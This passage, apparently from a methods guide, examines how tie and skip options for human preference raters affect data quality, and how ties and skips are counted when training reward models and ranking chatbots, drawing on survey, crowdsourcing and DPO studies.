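| "A" or "B", with no other option | One item seems better, if only slightly | Whether she was sure or guessed |
| "Equally good" (tie) | She compared the items and found no difference worth recording | Whether both are good or both are bad |
| "Both good" or "both bad" | A tie, plus a verdict on quality | Which item is slightly better |
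| "Cannot tell" (skip) | She has not judged the pair | Why not, unless the screen asks |
| "A slightly better", "A much better" | A direction and a strength | How certain she is |

A skip differs from a tie in that the rater makes no judgement about the items. Suppose 30 of 100 raters decline to choose between the two candle-wax answers. If those raters think both methods would get the wax out, the answers deserve similar scores. If they have never cleaned a carpet, the researchers learn only that they need other raters. With a single "same or not sure" button, the researchers couldn't tell these cases apart. Christiano and colleagues could count ties and leave out skips only because their contractors had a button for each.

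Survey researchers have met the same problem with "don't know" answers. *Scale sensitive response behavior*, an article on survey question design, summarises five reasons, besides lack of knowledge, that Krosnick and Fabrigar gave in 1997 for why people choose this answer. People may have mixed feelings, hold a neutral view that the scale doesn't offer, fail to understand the question, be unsure what the points on the scale mean, or want to save effort. In a preference task, a rater with a neutral view should choose "equally good" and one who doesn't understand the question should skip, but neither option suits a rater with mixed feelings well.

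Some projects offer two tie options, one for "both good" and one for "both bad". A 2013 search-engine study, for example, let judges call two documents equally relevant or equally non-relevant. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so it treats both kinds of tie the same. Developers can still use the "both bad" answers to find questions the model keeps failing, which a single tie option would hide.

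Strength of preference is different from certainty. A rater can be sure that one answer is slightly better, or suspect that it is much better but be unable to check the facts. A "slightly better" option therefore cannot replace a "cannot tell" option.

### What a forced guess is worth

Gustav Fechner, who developed the paired-choice method more than 150 years ago, let participants answer "undecided" and counted half of those answers for each option. This is harmless if undecided people can't tell which item is better, but it loses information if they lean slightly towards the better item and don't trust their impression.

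Jenadeleh, Zagermann and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Relaxed forced choice improves performance of visual quality assessment methods*. They showed 254 Mechanical Turk workers pairs of images filled with black dots and asked which image had more. One image always had 300 dots and the other had between 302 and 340, so every question had a correct answer. Each worker judged 40 pairs with two buttons and 40 with a third "not sure" button, in random order. The images stayed visible for five seconds, and workers then had three more seconds to answer. The researchers also included ten very easy pairs in each format and removed 19 workers who failed three or more of them or left too many questions unanswered.

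The remaining 235 workers pressed "not sure" on 10% of the pairs when they could. They were right 71.7% of the time when they had to choose and 70.3% of the time when they had the extra button, counting each "not sure" as half right. Forcing a choice replaced 931 "not sure" answers with 603 more right answers and 328 more wrong ones. If the button did not affect the other answers, workers guessed right about 65% of the time, rather than 50%, on pairs where they would otherwise have pressed "not sure".

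Jenadeleh and colleagues still favour the "not sure" button. They report that with the button, the curve they fitted to the answers followed the data better, and accuracy rose more consistently with the number of extra dots. Removing guesses takes out noise as well as information, so each format can do better on a different measure. The researchers estimated that people needed about 25 extra dots to be right 75% of the time in the forced format and about 27 with the button, so thresholds from the two formats should not be compared.

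The button made the work only slightly less demanding. After each format, workers rated their workload on six scales from 0 to 100. Median mental demand was 77.5 with two buttons and 75 with three, a small but statistically significant difference. None of the other scales differed significantly, and median overall workload was 57.5 in both formats. This is much weaker support than the option's reputation suggests. *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (2021) used a "not sure" button partly because an earlier study of image compression had credited it with reducing stress and fatigue. According to Jenadeleh and colleagues, that earlier study gave no experimental evidence for this. However, the workload ratings came from counting dots, a task with no moral weight, and forcing people to rank two answers about suicide or abortion might be far more unpleasant.

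*Forced choice and ordinal discrete rating assessment of image quality* (1997) found that forced choice was significantly better than a rating scale at detecting small differences between compressed and uncompressed images. In the forced choice, viewers picked the uncompressed image as better 66.8% of the time. Because the experiment compared forced choice with ratings, it is weak evidence against adding a tie option.

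### The easy way out

Another argument for forced choice is that people who can avoid a question often will. Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002) examined this in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, using nine experiments from three household surveys. They compared two predictions. If "no opinion" options let people without a view say so, they should remove non-attitudes from the data. If the options invite satisficing, they should also remove real opinions that people could have reported with some effort.

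People with the least education were the most likely to choose these options. The options also reduced the number of usable answers without improving the quality of those that remained. Many survey researchers took this as a reason to leave them out. A 2024 article, *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, calls this view conventional wisdom and argues that it needs reassessment, while accepting that some people do satisfice.

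The link with education is inconclusive, because people with less schooling may also know less about a policy and have no opinion to report. The interviews were about public affairs and date from around 1990. Crowdworkers paid by the item have a stronger reason to hurry than the people interviewed did.

But removing the skip button does not make a hurried worker careful. A worker who has decided not to read can click "A" just as quickly, which adds a random label to the data instead of a harmless skip. A skip option does more damage when the rater would have looked for another ten seconds without it. The share of such raters will vary between projects, and the survey experiments don't measure it for paid labelling.

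Adding tie and skip buttons also changes how random answers appear in the data. In a hypothetical example, raters pay attention to 70% of items and always choose A or B on those. On the other 30%, they click at random among A, B, tie and skip. Half of those random clicks will be ties or skips, so 15% of all answers will look like indecision but come from random clicking.

### Ties in search judgements

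Hui and Berberich (2021) compared the formats in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*. Workers on CrowdFlower saw a search query and two web pages and chose the more relevant page. They had to pick one in the strict format but could also call the pages equivalent in the weak format. The researchers used 12 queries with 12 pages each, giving 66 pairs per query, and collected at least three judgements of every pair in each format.

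When workers could declare a tie, they did so in 39% of their judgements. Agreement between workers, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.498 in the strict format and 0.253 in the weak format, which allowed ties. To find the source of the disagreement, Hui and Berberich counted a preference for either page as the same answer, so that the data recorded only whether a worker had declared a tie. Kappa fell to 0.073, which means that workers hardly agreed on which pairs were close enough to call equal. The instructions had apparently left each worker to decide how close a pair had to be.

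Hui and Berberich also tested transitivity, which means that somebody who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Transitive judgements save money because researchers can infer some comparisons instead of paying for them. After they combined the workers' answers, 96% of strict triples and 75% of weak triples were transitive. The gap is partly due to the number of possible answers. Three random forced choices are transitive 75% of the time, because only two of the eight possible patterns are circular. With a tie option, three random answers are transitive 48% of the time (13 of 27 patterns), so the weak judgements were still well above chance.

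Nearly all the trouble came from triples with several ties.

| Triples in the weak format | Share that were transitive |
|---|---|
| No ties | 98% |
| One tie | 90% |
| Two or three ties | 32% |

A may be slightly better than B, and B slightly better than C, with each gap so small that workers call both pairs ties. The gap between A and C can still be large enough to notice. A project that infers "A equals C" from the two ties will often be wrong, even if every worker was careful.

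There is little evidence that either format is faster. After they had finished reading, workers took an average of 1.8 seconds to choose in the strict format and 2.1 seconds in the weak one. Hui and Berberich describe strict judgements as faster, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.100). Total time, including reading, was slightly longer in the strict format (34 seconds against 32), but that difference was not significant either.

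Label quality is harder to compare. Trained judges at TREC, a long-running programme for evaluating search engines, had produced the reference labels by grading each page separately. Both pages had the same grade in 216 of the 792 pairs. If these pairs count as ties, workers in the strict format can never match them, and the weak format comes out slightly ahead, with 61% agreement against 59%. Hui and Berberich prefer to assume that workers in the strict format would match the judges' unknown preference on half of these pairs. This raises strict agreement to 74% and puts the strict format ahead.

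The 576 pairs that the judges did rank are a fairer test. Strict workers agreed with the judges on 81% of them and chose the opposite page on 19%. Weak workers agreed on 62%, chose the opposite page on 7% and declared a tie on 31%. The tie button therefore removed most of the wrong choices, but it removed a larger number of correct ones. Assuming the other answers stayed the same, workers who had to choose were right on about 62% of the pairs they would otherwise have tied, close to the figure for the dots.

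### Is indecision a coin flip?

Questions about dots and search results have something like a correct answer, but McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) studied choices without one in *Indecision Modeling*. They asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and described each patient by age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. One group of 62 people could answer "flip a coin", while another group of 60 had to choose a patient. Both groups answered 15 questions.

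The researchers called the patient with more votes in each pair the majority patient and the other the minority patient. The group with the coin option cast 581 votes for majority patients, 74 for minority patients and 275 for the coin. The forced-choice group cast 751 votes for majority patients and 149 for minority patients. If people want a coin flip only when the patients seem equal, then counting each coin vote as half a vote for each patient should reproduce the forced-choice result.

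| Treatment of the votes | Majority patient's share |
|---|---|
| Coin votes dropped | 88.7% |
| Coin votes split equally | 77.3% |
| Forced choice | 83.4% |

McElfresh and colleagues found that neither treatment matched (p < 0.01). The forced group favoured the majority patient more than an equal split would predict, as though about 71% of the coin votes had gone to that patient. The comparison is limited because the groups contained different people and each person cast 15 votes, but the result agrees with the other two experiments.

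| Task | Neutral answers when allowed | How they seem to divide when forced |
|---|---|---|
| Counting dots | 10% | 65% right, 35% wrong |
| Ranking web pages | 31% | 62% with the trained judges, 38% against |
| Allocating a kidney | 30% | 71% for the majority patient, 29% against |

All three estimates are rough because they assume that the extra button changes no other answers. Even so, they suggest that people without a firm view are unlikely to guess at random when they have to choose.

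That result supports forced choice only if researchers want to know which way people lean. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. When people had to choose, they overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the patient who drank less. When they could flip a coin, most did. The forced answers are consistent and informative, but they turn a reason that most people thought too slight to act on into a near-unanimous verdict. If, hypothetically, 95 of 100 forced answers favoured the lighter drinker, the Bradley–Terry formula would put that patient almost 3 points ahead, and a system trained on those scores would treat one drink as decisive.

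People may also choose the coin for several reasons. The patients may seem nearly equal, both may seem deserving, neither may seem acceptable, or each may be better in a different respect. Some people prefer not to "play god". In a larger study, McElfresh and colleagues gave participants 40 pairs each and fitted a separate mathematical model for each reason. Of the 106 people who used the coin at least once, 29 were best described by a model in which small differences cause indecision, and 22 by one in which people hesitate when both patients have strong claims. A general-purpose neural network was the best fit for another 30. The researchers fitted the models to only 20 answers per person, so they could not say with much confidence why any individual had chosen the coin.

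The wording also matters here, because "Flip a coin" does not mean the same thing as "I cannot decide." Flipping a coin is a decision about how to allocate the kidney, and someone who considers a lottery fair may choose it without hesitation.

### Indifference and inner conflict

Flanigan and Si (2026) distinguish two of these reasons in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. They suppose that a person judges a decision by several priorities, such as saving the most people and protecting family, and that she cannot always trade one against another. She is indifferent to whether a runaway trolley hits a plastic bag or an old sandwich because nothing she cares about is at stake. If she has to choose between her mother and 1,000 strangers, she is in conflict because she has strong reasons for each choice.

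Their model keeps the evidence for each option separate. Let s⁺ be the weighted evidence for option A and s⁻ the weighted evidence for B. Then

total strength r = s⁺ + s⁻

lead of A over B κ = s⁺ − s⁻

(This κ is not the measure of agreement.) If r is below a threshold, the person is indifferent. If r is above it but the lead is small relative to r, she is in conflict. Suppose both thresholds are 0.25. With evidence of 0.05 against 0.03, r is 0.08 and she is indifferent. With evidence of 0.46 against 0.44, r is 0.90 and she is in conflict, because the lead of 0.02 is far below a quarter of 0.90. Bradley–Terry would use only the lead, which is 0.02 in both cases.

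Flanigan and Si simulated what happens when such a person has to choose anyway. Their simulated people chose between pairs of candidates, each described by five features. A program used these choices to estimate how much weight each person gave to each feature, and then to pick the best of five candidates for them. The program treated every choice as following the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, but when undecided, the simulated people instead flipped a coin, followed their most important decisive feature, or favoured the candidate most like themselves.

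| Behaviour when forced | Average loss in the choices learned | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follow the top feature | 1.1% | 17% |
| Favour someone similar | 2.6% | 39% |

The percentages are shares of the difference in value between the best and worst available choices. Forcing an answer did little harm to ordinary decisions but could cause serious mistakes in rare ones. Choosing at random also did less damage on average than a systematic bias, even though the simulated people with the bias would have looked more consistent on repeated pairs.

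Recording indecision made learning faster. With moderate thresholds, the error in the estimated weights after 100 questions was 0.014 if people could report indecision and 0.16 if they gave well-behaved forced answers, on a scale where the largest possible error is 2. Reports of indecision help because they show which differences matter about equally to a person. If someone says she is torn between a patient who is 20 years younger and one with two more children, her answer shows that 20 years and two children weigh about the same to her. If she prefers the younger patient, her answer shows only that age matters more in that pair.

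In the simulation, a single "undecided" button worked almost as well as separate buttons for indifference and conflict. This doesn't show that one button can also cover both ties and skips, because every undecided person in the simulation had weighed the options and reported the result accurately. A crowdworker might press "undecided" because a video failed to load, and a program that treats her answer as evidence that the options are evenly balanced will learn something false.

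The size of the gain also depends on ideal conditions. The program chose each question to be as informative as possible, whereas many labelling projects fix their pairs in advance. It also dealt with one person at a time, while a crowd project may get only a few answers from each rater. Flanigan and Si warn that real people may overuse the indecision option to avoid effort, as Krosnick and colleagues warned about surveys. When indecision was extremely common, the idealised forced answers did better. Recording conflict is still useful for identifying decisions that people do not want a machine to treat as settled.

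### How instructions and pay change the use of skips

Researchers can discourage ties without forbidding them by defining what counts as a tie. Yuan and colleagues, for example, set the largest speed difference allowed for a tie in their driving task. A written threshold like this addresses the disagreement that Hui and Berberich found. For chatbot answers, the instruction might say, "Choose 'equal' only if you would not mind which answer you received." A scale without a midpoint removes the tie option but still lets raters report a slight preference.

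Pay often works against honest skipping. If a project pays for each completed label and nothing for a skip, a rater loses money by skipping a pair she cannot judge. If it pays the same for both, she can earn money by skipping everything. *Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) proposes a bonus based on golden questions hidden in the task. A right answer multiplies the bonus, a skip leaves it unchanged, and one wrong answer reduces it to zero.

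The multiplier is 1/T, where T is the minimum probability of being right that the researchers want raters to have before they answer. A rater who is right with probability p multiplies her bonus by p/T on average if she answers and leaves it unchanged if she skips. Answering therefore raises her expected bonus only when p is greater than T.

In Shah and Zhou's example, the threshold T is 50%, so the bonus starts at 10 cents and doubles with each of three right answers, reaching 80 cents. This would not work for a choice between two items, because even a guess is right half the time and nobody would gain by skipping. With a threshold of 75%, the bonus would start at 33.75 cents and rise by a third with each right answer, to 45, 60 and then 80 cents. If a rater is 60% sure, answering would reduce her bonus to 0.8 times its value on average, so she should skip. If she is 90% sure, answering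 would raise it to 1.2 times its value on average, so she should answer.

The rule also pays little for random clicking. With three golden questions, someone who guesses every time has a one-in-eight chance of earning the full 80 cents, and so earns 10 cents on average. An additive rule, which pays a fixed amount for each right answer, would pay the same person an average of 40 cents. But someone who skips everything collects 33.75 cents under the multiplying rule. Shah and Zhou prove that this loophole cannot be closed completely, because any rule that paid the minimum for skipping everything would give people who are unsure of every question a reason to guess. They also prove that theirs is the only rule that both rewards honest skipping and pays the minimum to someone whose attempted golden answers are all wrong.

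The researchers tested the skip button and the new pay rule on Mechanical Turk in nine tasks, such as labelling images and transcribing speech. For each task, 35 workers used an ordinary screen with fixed pay per right answer, 35 had the skip button and the new rule, and 35 could also say how confident they were. Workers with the skip button made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted. Because skipping left less data, the researchers also took majority votes among 3 to 11 workers in the five multiple-choice tasks. The skip format still produced fewer errors in most cases, often half as many or less, at a similar or lower cost. When workers could state their confidence, the answers they were more confident in were more often correct.

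The experiment changed the button and the pay together, so it cannot show how much the pay rule contributed. Shah and Zhou say that workers who see a rule only briefly will not fully understand it, and Shah and Zhou would not expect moderate changes in the amounts to affect the results much. An "I'm not sure" button with a request to use it wisely might have produced part of the improvement.

A more basic difficulty with preference labels is that the proof requires every question to have one correct answer and the golden questions to be a random sample of all the questions. In a preference task, only the clear pairs can be golden. A rater who realises this knows that close pairs will never affect her bonus, so she has no financial reason to skip them honestly. On questions of taste, the rule would reward her for predicting the researchers' answer instead of reporting her own. She also loses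 the whole bonus if she gets one golden question wrong. Even if she is careful and gets each one right 95% of the time, she has a 14% chance of losing it with three golden questions and a 40% chance with ten.

For such tasks, it is safer to pay the same amount for every pair and use a short menu to ask raters why they skipped. The menu makes skipping about as much work as answering, which reduces the temptation to skip, though it may also deter a few people who have good reasons. Each reason, such as "The video did not play", "I do not know enough about this subject" or "I do not understand the question", needs a different fix.

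### Matching the format to the purpose

The right format depends on what the researchers will do with a weak preference.

| Purpose | Suitable options | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a small difference between two models | Forced choice, with a skip for broken or incomprehensible items | Weak leanings add up over many raters |
| Training on ordinary tastes | "Slightly" and "much" better on each side, with a separate skip | Keeps weak preferences but marks them as weak |
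| Applying a written policy | A choice, a tie with a written definition, and a skip that sends the pair to an expert | Ties and gaps in the policy need different responses |
| Judging facts | A choice and a skip, possibly with a bonus for honest skipping | A confident minority may know more than a guessing majority |
| Learning people's moral priorities | A choice, "no important difference", "torn between them" and a skip | A forced answer can exaggerate a reason that people would not act on |

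The format in the second row is a compromise that none of these experiments tested directly. It helps only if developers keep the grades, since collapsing them into "chosen" and "rejected" turns it back into a forced choice.

A pilot can settle much of the remaining doubt about which options to offer. In the walking-robot task, the researchers could randomly split the raters into two equal groups and show both the same clips. One group would choose between "left is better" and "right is better", while the other could also choose "no difference under the rules" or "I cannot judge this pair". If the forced-choice group divides evenly on the pairs that the other group calls equal, offering a tie button loses little information. If it divides 70 to 30, the researchers must decide whether they want the robot to learn a preference of that size.

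## Counting ties and skips in the data

Researchers who give raters tie and skip buttons must decide how to count those responses. Suppose that 100 raters compare answers A and B, and that 40 choose A, 30 choose B and 30 call the two equally good.

### Dropping ties or splitting them

Suppose that out of 100 votes, 40 favour A, 30 favour B and 30 are ties. If researchers delete the ties, A has 40 of the remaining 70 votes, or 57.1%, which is how often raters favour A when they see a difference. Researchers can instead count each tie as half a vote for each side. A then has 55 of 100 votes, or 55%, which is its average result over all the comparisons, including ties.

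If t is the share of ties and p is A's share after dropping them, then

half-vote share = ½ + (1 − t)(p − ½)

Half votes therefore pull every result towards 50%, especially when ties are common. But the evidence that A is better hardly changes, because half votes also reduce the variation due to chance. With ties dropped, A's lead over 50% is 7.1 points, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 5.9 points. With half votes, the lead is 5 points and the standard error is 4.2. Both leads are about 1.2 standard errors. A researcher who enters "55 out of 100" into an ordinary test for yes-or-no votes will get a lead of only 1.0 standard errors and will understate the evidence.

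Half votes are common. *Fine-grained subjective visual quality assessment for high-fidelity compressed images* (Testolina, Jenadeleh and colleagues, 2024) collected about 440,000 responses and split every "not sure" answer into half a vote for each option. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar rule at Arena, which has counted a draw as both a win and a loss. If one model leads another by 100 Elo points, its expected score under the rating formula is 0.64. A draw scores 0.5, so it lowers the leader's rating and raises the other model's.

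Training a reward model on a target of 0.5 for ties is another form of the same method. Christiano and colleagues did this by putting half the weight of a tie on each clip. Over all 100 votes in the example, the loss is −55 log P(A) − 45 log P(B), which is smallest when P(A) is 55%.

Developers may get similar results whether they use this target or drop the ties. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on training models to predict what happens next in simulated puzzles, compares the two options on three puzzles with two training methods. On the box-pushing game Sokoban, including ties reduced the prediction error from 0.115 to 0.086 for one method but raised it from 0.078 to 0.085 for the other. Most differences were within the margin of error. A program supplied the labels and declared a tie only when two predictions had exactly the same error, so the test doesn't cover the vaguer ties that people report.

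### Giving ties their own probability

The Bradley–Terry formula allows only two outcomes, a win for A or a win for B. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper added ties in 1967, and Roger Davidson added them in a different way in 1970. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains both models. If A and B have scores a and b, their strengths are λ₁ = exp(a) and λ₂ = exp(b).

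Rao and Kupper assumed that people cannot perceive very small differences. A rater compares the two items with some random error and declares a tie if the difference she perceives is below a threshold. The probabilities are

P(A) = λ₁ / (λ₁ + φλ₂)

P(B) = λ₂ / (λ₂ + φλ₁)

P(tie) = (φ² − 1)λ₁λ₂ / [(λ₁ + φλ₂)(λ₂ + φλ₁)]

The threshold is ln φ, on the same scale as the scores. If φ is 1, the model gives ties zero probability and becomes the Bradley–Terry model.

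Davidson started from a rule about choices instead of a theory of perception. He wanted A's wins and B's wins to stay in the ratio λ₁ to λ₂ however many ties there were, and he made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

P(A) = λ₁ / D

P(B) = λ₂ / D

P(tie) = ν√(λ₁λ₂) / D

where D = λ₁ + λ₂ + ν√(λ₁λ₂). The parameter ν shows how likely a tie is, compared with a win for either side, when the items are equally strong. At ν = 0 there are no ties. (Chen and colleagues write 2ν where this version has ν, so their parameter is half as large.)

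In the example, Davidson's strength ratio is 40/30, or 4/3, and ν is 30/√(40 × 30), or 0.87. For Rao–Kupper, P(A) = 0.4 requires φ to be 1.5 times the strength ratio, and P(B) = 0.3 requires φ times the ratio to be 7/3. The ratio is therefore about 1.25 and φ about 1.87, so the threshold, ln φ, is 0.63. The Rao–Kupper ratio is lower than 4/3 because a threshold removes a larger proportion of the weaker item's wins than of the stronger item's, so the remaining wins exaggerate the gap.

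| Treatment of the 30 ties | Strength ratio, A to B | Lead in score | A's share if there were no ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 1.33 | 0.29 | 57.1% |
| Half votes or a 0.5 target | 1.22 | 0.20 | 55.0% |
| Davidson | 1.33 | 0.29 | 57.1% |
| Rao–Kupper | 1.25 | 0.22 | 55.5% |

For a single pair, Davidson's model gives the same ratio as dropping the ties, but the two differ when many pairs share one tie parameter. Suppose C beats D by 20 votes to 15, with 65 ties, and many other pairs have already fixed the tie parameter ν at 0.87. Dropping the ties gives C 57.1% again. But at this ν, even two equally strong items should tie only 30% of the time, so the extra ties count as evidence that C and D are close. The model's strength ratio falls to 1.15, which gives C 53.6%.

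### Which count predicts a forced choice?

The dot-counting, web-page and kidney experiments each had versions of the same task with and without a neutral button, so they allow a rough test of these methods. The table shows the result of applying each method to the votes from the version with the button, next to what people chose when they had to pick. The percentages are for the correct image, the page that the trained judges ranked higher, and the patient most people chose, respectively.

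| Task | Half votes | Rao–Kupper | Ties dropped, or Davidson | Actual forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting dots | 70% | 71% | 73% | 72% |
| Ranking web pages | 78% | 82% | 90% | 81% |
| Allocating a kidney | 77% | 81% | 89% | 83% |

In all three tasks, the forced-choice result falls between the results from counting ties as half votes and from dropping them. Splitting ties equally ignores which way undecided people lean, while dropping ties assumes that they lean as strongly as everyone else. The Rao–Kupper estimate is within about two points of the forced-choice result each time. This comparison is only a rough guide, because the calculation treats each experiment's pooled votes as a single pair, although some pairs were much harder than others.

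### How common ties are

Ties make up a large share of many preference datasets. In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024) found that 29.4% of the human votes in one release of Arena conversations were ties. They also found ties in 17.0% of the 383,000 pairs of chatbot answers in UltraFeedback, but there a tie means GPT-4 gave both answers the same score. Tang and colleagues report that ties made up 30–40% of votes in three Arena datasets covering text chat, web search and questions about images.

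*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) reports much lower tie rates for Arena. Among pairs of models with at least 200 votes that picked a winner, the median tie rate was 11.4%, and one pair in ten had a rate above 22.9%. Arena voters can also say that both answers are bad, and Lee does not say whether these votes count as ties. If not, that may explain part of the gap.

Lee found that ties were more common between closely matched models. When the winner had no more than 60% of the votes that picked a side, the median tie rate was 21.1%. Across all pairs, the correlation between the tie rate and the size of the lead was −0.575. The study's main analysis has only 34 well-sampled pairs of models, six of which fall within the 60% limit, so the 21.1% is probably based on very few pairs.

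Lee drops ties in that analysis and compares the result with two other ways of counting. One uses half votes. The other, a pessimistic count, treats every tie as a loss for whichever model comes first in the listing. For a pair at the 10th percentile, closer than nine-tenths of the others, the lead over 50% was 13.3 points with ties dropped, 10.5 with half votes and 9.3 with the pessimistic count. (The main analysis puts the first figure at 8.2 points without explaining the difference, so the direction of the change is more dependable than the numbers.)

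The pessimistic count is useful only as a stress test. In the 40–30–30 example, it would give A 40% if A were listed first and 70% if B were. Lee's estimate of the votes needed to detect the lead at the 10th percentile rises from 186 to 300 with half votes. This increase matches what the smaller lead alone would produce. The estimate leaves out the lower variability of half votes, so it overstates how many extra votes they require.

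### Equal models or an easy question?

The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models both make ties most likely when two items are equally strong. Tang and colleagues question this assumption for rankings of chatbots. If someone asks for the capital of France, a strong chatbot and a weak one will both answer Paris, so the tie gives little information about their relative strength.

They tested the idea by replaying the votes in the three Arena datasets in order. Before each vote, a rating system predicted a win, a loss or a draw from the two models' current ratings. In one version, the system updated the ratings after every vote, and in the other, only after wins and losses. Skipping the updates after draws improved the predictions in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and rating system, even though the system still had to predict the draws. Skipping the same number of updates at random did not help.

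The gains were small. For Bradley–Terry ratings on the web-search data, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Averaged over the three datasets, the relative improvement ranged from 0.5% to 3%, depending on the rating system. Arena's half votes therefore slightly reduced accuracy in these data, but removing them would probably not change the rankings much.

To see where draws occur, the researchers had the AI model GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 questions for difficulty and subjectivity from 0 to 5. Draws were 37% more likely on questions rated 0 for difficulty and 35% more likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity. The difference in rating between the two models being compared had little effect on draws. Even in the tenth of votes where that difference was largest, draws were only 4–11% less likely than usual.

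This result from Tang and colleagues conflicts with Lee's finding that ties nearly double among close models. The studies may disagree because Lee measures closeness by the votes between two particular models, while Tang and colleagues use overall ratings, which can be similar for models that differ a lot head to head. They may also have counted "both bad" votes differently. Neither explanation has been tested, so a ranking that treats every tie as evidence of equal strength rests on a disputed assumption.

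The objection is weaker for reward models, which score individual answers. If two answers both correctly name Paris, they should get similar scores, even if very different models wrote them. A developer could therefore leave ties out of a chatbot ranking but keep them when training a reward model on the same votes.

### Training on three-way labels

Guo and colleagues' method, TODO, adds the Rao–Kupper formula to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Ordinary DPO needs a winner in every pair, so it learns to favour one of two tied answers. With TODO, a tie pushes the two answers' scores together.

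The researchers trained two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B, on sets of 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs in which 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% were ties. TODO generally did better than DPO, but most of its advantage did not come from the ties. When trained without ties, Mistral averaged 66.2% with DPO and 71.0% with TODO on six tests of knowledge and reasoning. Making 20% of the pairs ties raised TODO's average only to 71.2%. Even without ties, TODO requires the preferred answer to win by more than the threshold, and this extra margin may account for the gain over DPO.

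Guo and colleagues trained Mistral on human votes from Arena and tested how often it predicted the preferred answer in pairs without ties. The effect of adding ties depended on the threshold they chose.

| Threshold (ln φ) | Trained without ties | Trained with 17% ties |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 76.8% | 78.5% |
| 0.2 | 77.0% | 77.9% |
| 0.5 | 77.5% | 77.9% |
| 0.8 | 77.3% | 76.4% |

DPO scored 77.5% without ties and 76.3% with them. TODO's best result is one point above DPO's score without ties. If this test had 1,500 pairs, like the UltraFeedback one, the difference would be 15 pairs and could be chance. The best threshold implies that equally good answers tie only 5% of the time, far below the 17% in the data, so it is more a training setting than a description of the voters.

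Chen and colleagues tried both tie formulas in DPO, for translation and summarisation. Adding near-equal pairs to ordinary DPO made the results worse. With either formula, they could include these pairs and performance stayed about as good as without them, while the trained model stayed closer to the original. The model also got better at recognising ties. On new translations, a model trained by ordinary DPO on clear pairs alone correctly identified 87% of clear pairs but only 33% of ties, while the Rao–Kupper version identified 75% of clear pairs and 72% of ties. But the researchers used automatic scores, not human labels, to decide which pairs were ties. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024), which argues that ignoring ties distorts the measured strength of preferences, also had no ties labelled by people.

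Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) have since collected human ties on a large scale. For *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, they hired professional raters to compare 182,000 pairs of AI-generated videos and record a win or a tie on visual quality, motion and match with the prompt. A plain Bradley–Terry reward model gave the two videos in many tied pairs very different scores. A Rao–Kupper version, trained in the same way, kept the score difference near zero for most ties and still separated clear winners from losers. That is good evidence that the formula works as intended, though it doesn't show how much using it improves the videos.

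*Reward Lightning* (2026) describes a newer video reward model that uses the same method. Both teams set the tie parameter to 5 by hand, which implies that two equally good videos tie 67% of the time. Developers who have tie labels from human annotators could estimate the parameter from those labels instead, as in the 40–30–30 example.

*SoliReward* (2025) gives another reason to keep ties. A reward model that learns only from winners and losers can give a few good videos extremely high scores for an irrelevant quirk, which a video generator will then learn to reproduce. Treating all videos that passed inspection as tied keeps their scores close together. The paper also warns that false ties make the reward model worse at telling videos apart. A "both good" button would supply useful ties directly.

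### Skips as missing data

A skip is a missing answer, and whether researchers can safely drop it depends on who skips. In another invented example, 100 people would split 60 to 40 in favour of A if they all answered.

| Who skips | Votes for A | Votes for B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 20% of each side | 48 | 32 | 60% |
| 10% of A's side, 40% of B's side | 54 | 24 | 69% |

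In the second row, skipping is unrelated to preference, so the researchers lose 20 labels but get the right share. Counting those skips as half votes would wrongly lower A's share to 58%. In the third row, dropping the skips exaggerates A's lead by nine points. This could happen if B is a long answer and many people who would like it give up before the end.

Researchers cannot detect the problem from the votes alone. If they see 54 votes for A, 24 for B and 22 skips, they know only that A's true share is between 54% (if everyone who skipped prefers B) and 76% (if they all prefer A). Collecting more votes in the same way would not narrow this range.

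Researchers can correct the bias if they know why raters skip. Suppose 50 of 100 raters own carpets, and 40% of owners prefer A, compared with 80% of the others. If every owner answers but half of the others skip, A gets 40 of 75 votes, or 53%. Averaging the two groups' shares with equal weight brings the figure back to 60%. This works only if, within each group, the people who skip have the same preferences as those who answer. It also assumes that researchers want everyone's opinion. If they want informed evidence about cleaning carpets, they may prefer to leave out people who say they cannot judge.

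A button with a vague label, such as "I can't decide", makes it hard to tell skips from ties. *A Margin-based MLE for Crowdsourced Partial Ranking* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2018) treats that answer as a sign that two items are too close to rank, and one version of its model is identical to the Rao–Kupper model. The website All Our Ideas lets voters who choose "I can't decide" give a reason, so researchers can count "both ideas are the same" as a tie and "I don't know enough" as missing data.

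To find out whether skips are biased, researchers could pay the same raters to look again at a random sample of skipped pairs and choose. If 69% of the original votes favoured A but most of the new answers favour B, dropping the skips was a mistake. This check is possible only if the database keeps each skip, along with the rater and the reason.

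## Getting raters to look again: replay, rewatching and time spent

A rater who misses the moment when a robot stumbles will probably not press the skip button, because she doesn't know she missed anything. Her label looks like any other in the database. Researchers can try to prevent such errors by getting raters to look at the items again or to spend longer on the first look.

### What a single look misses

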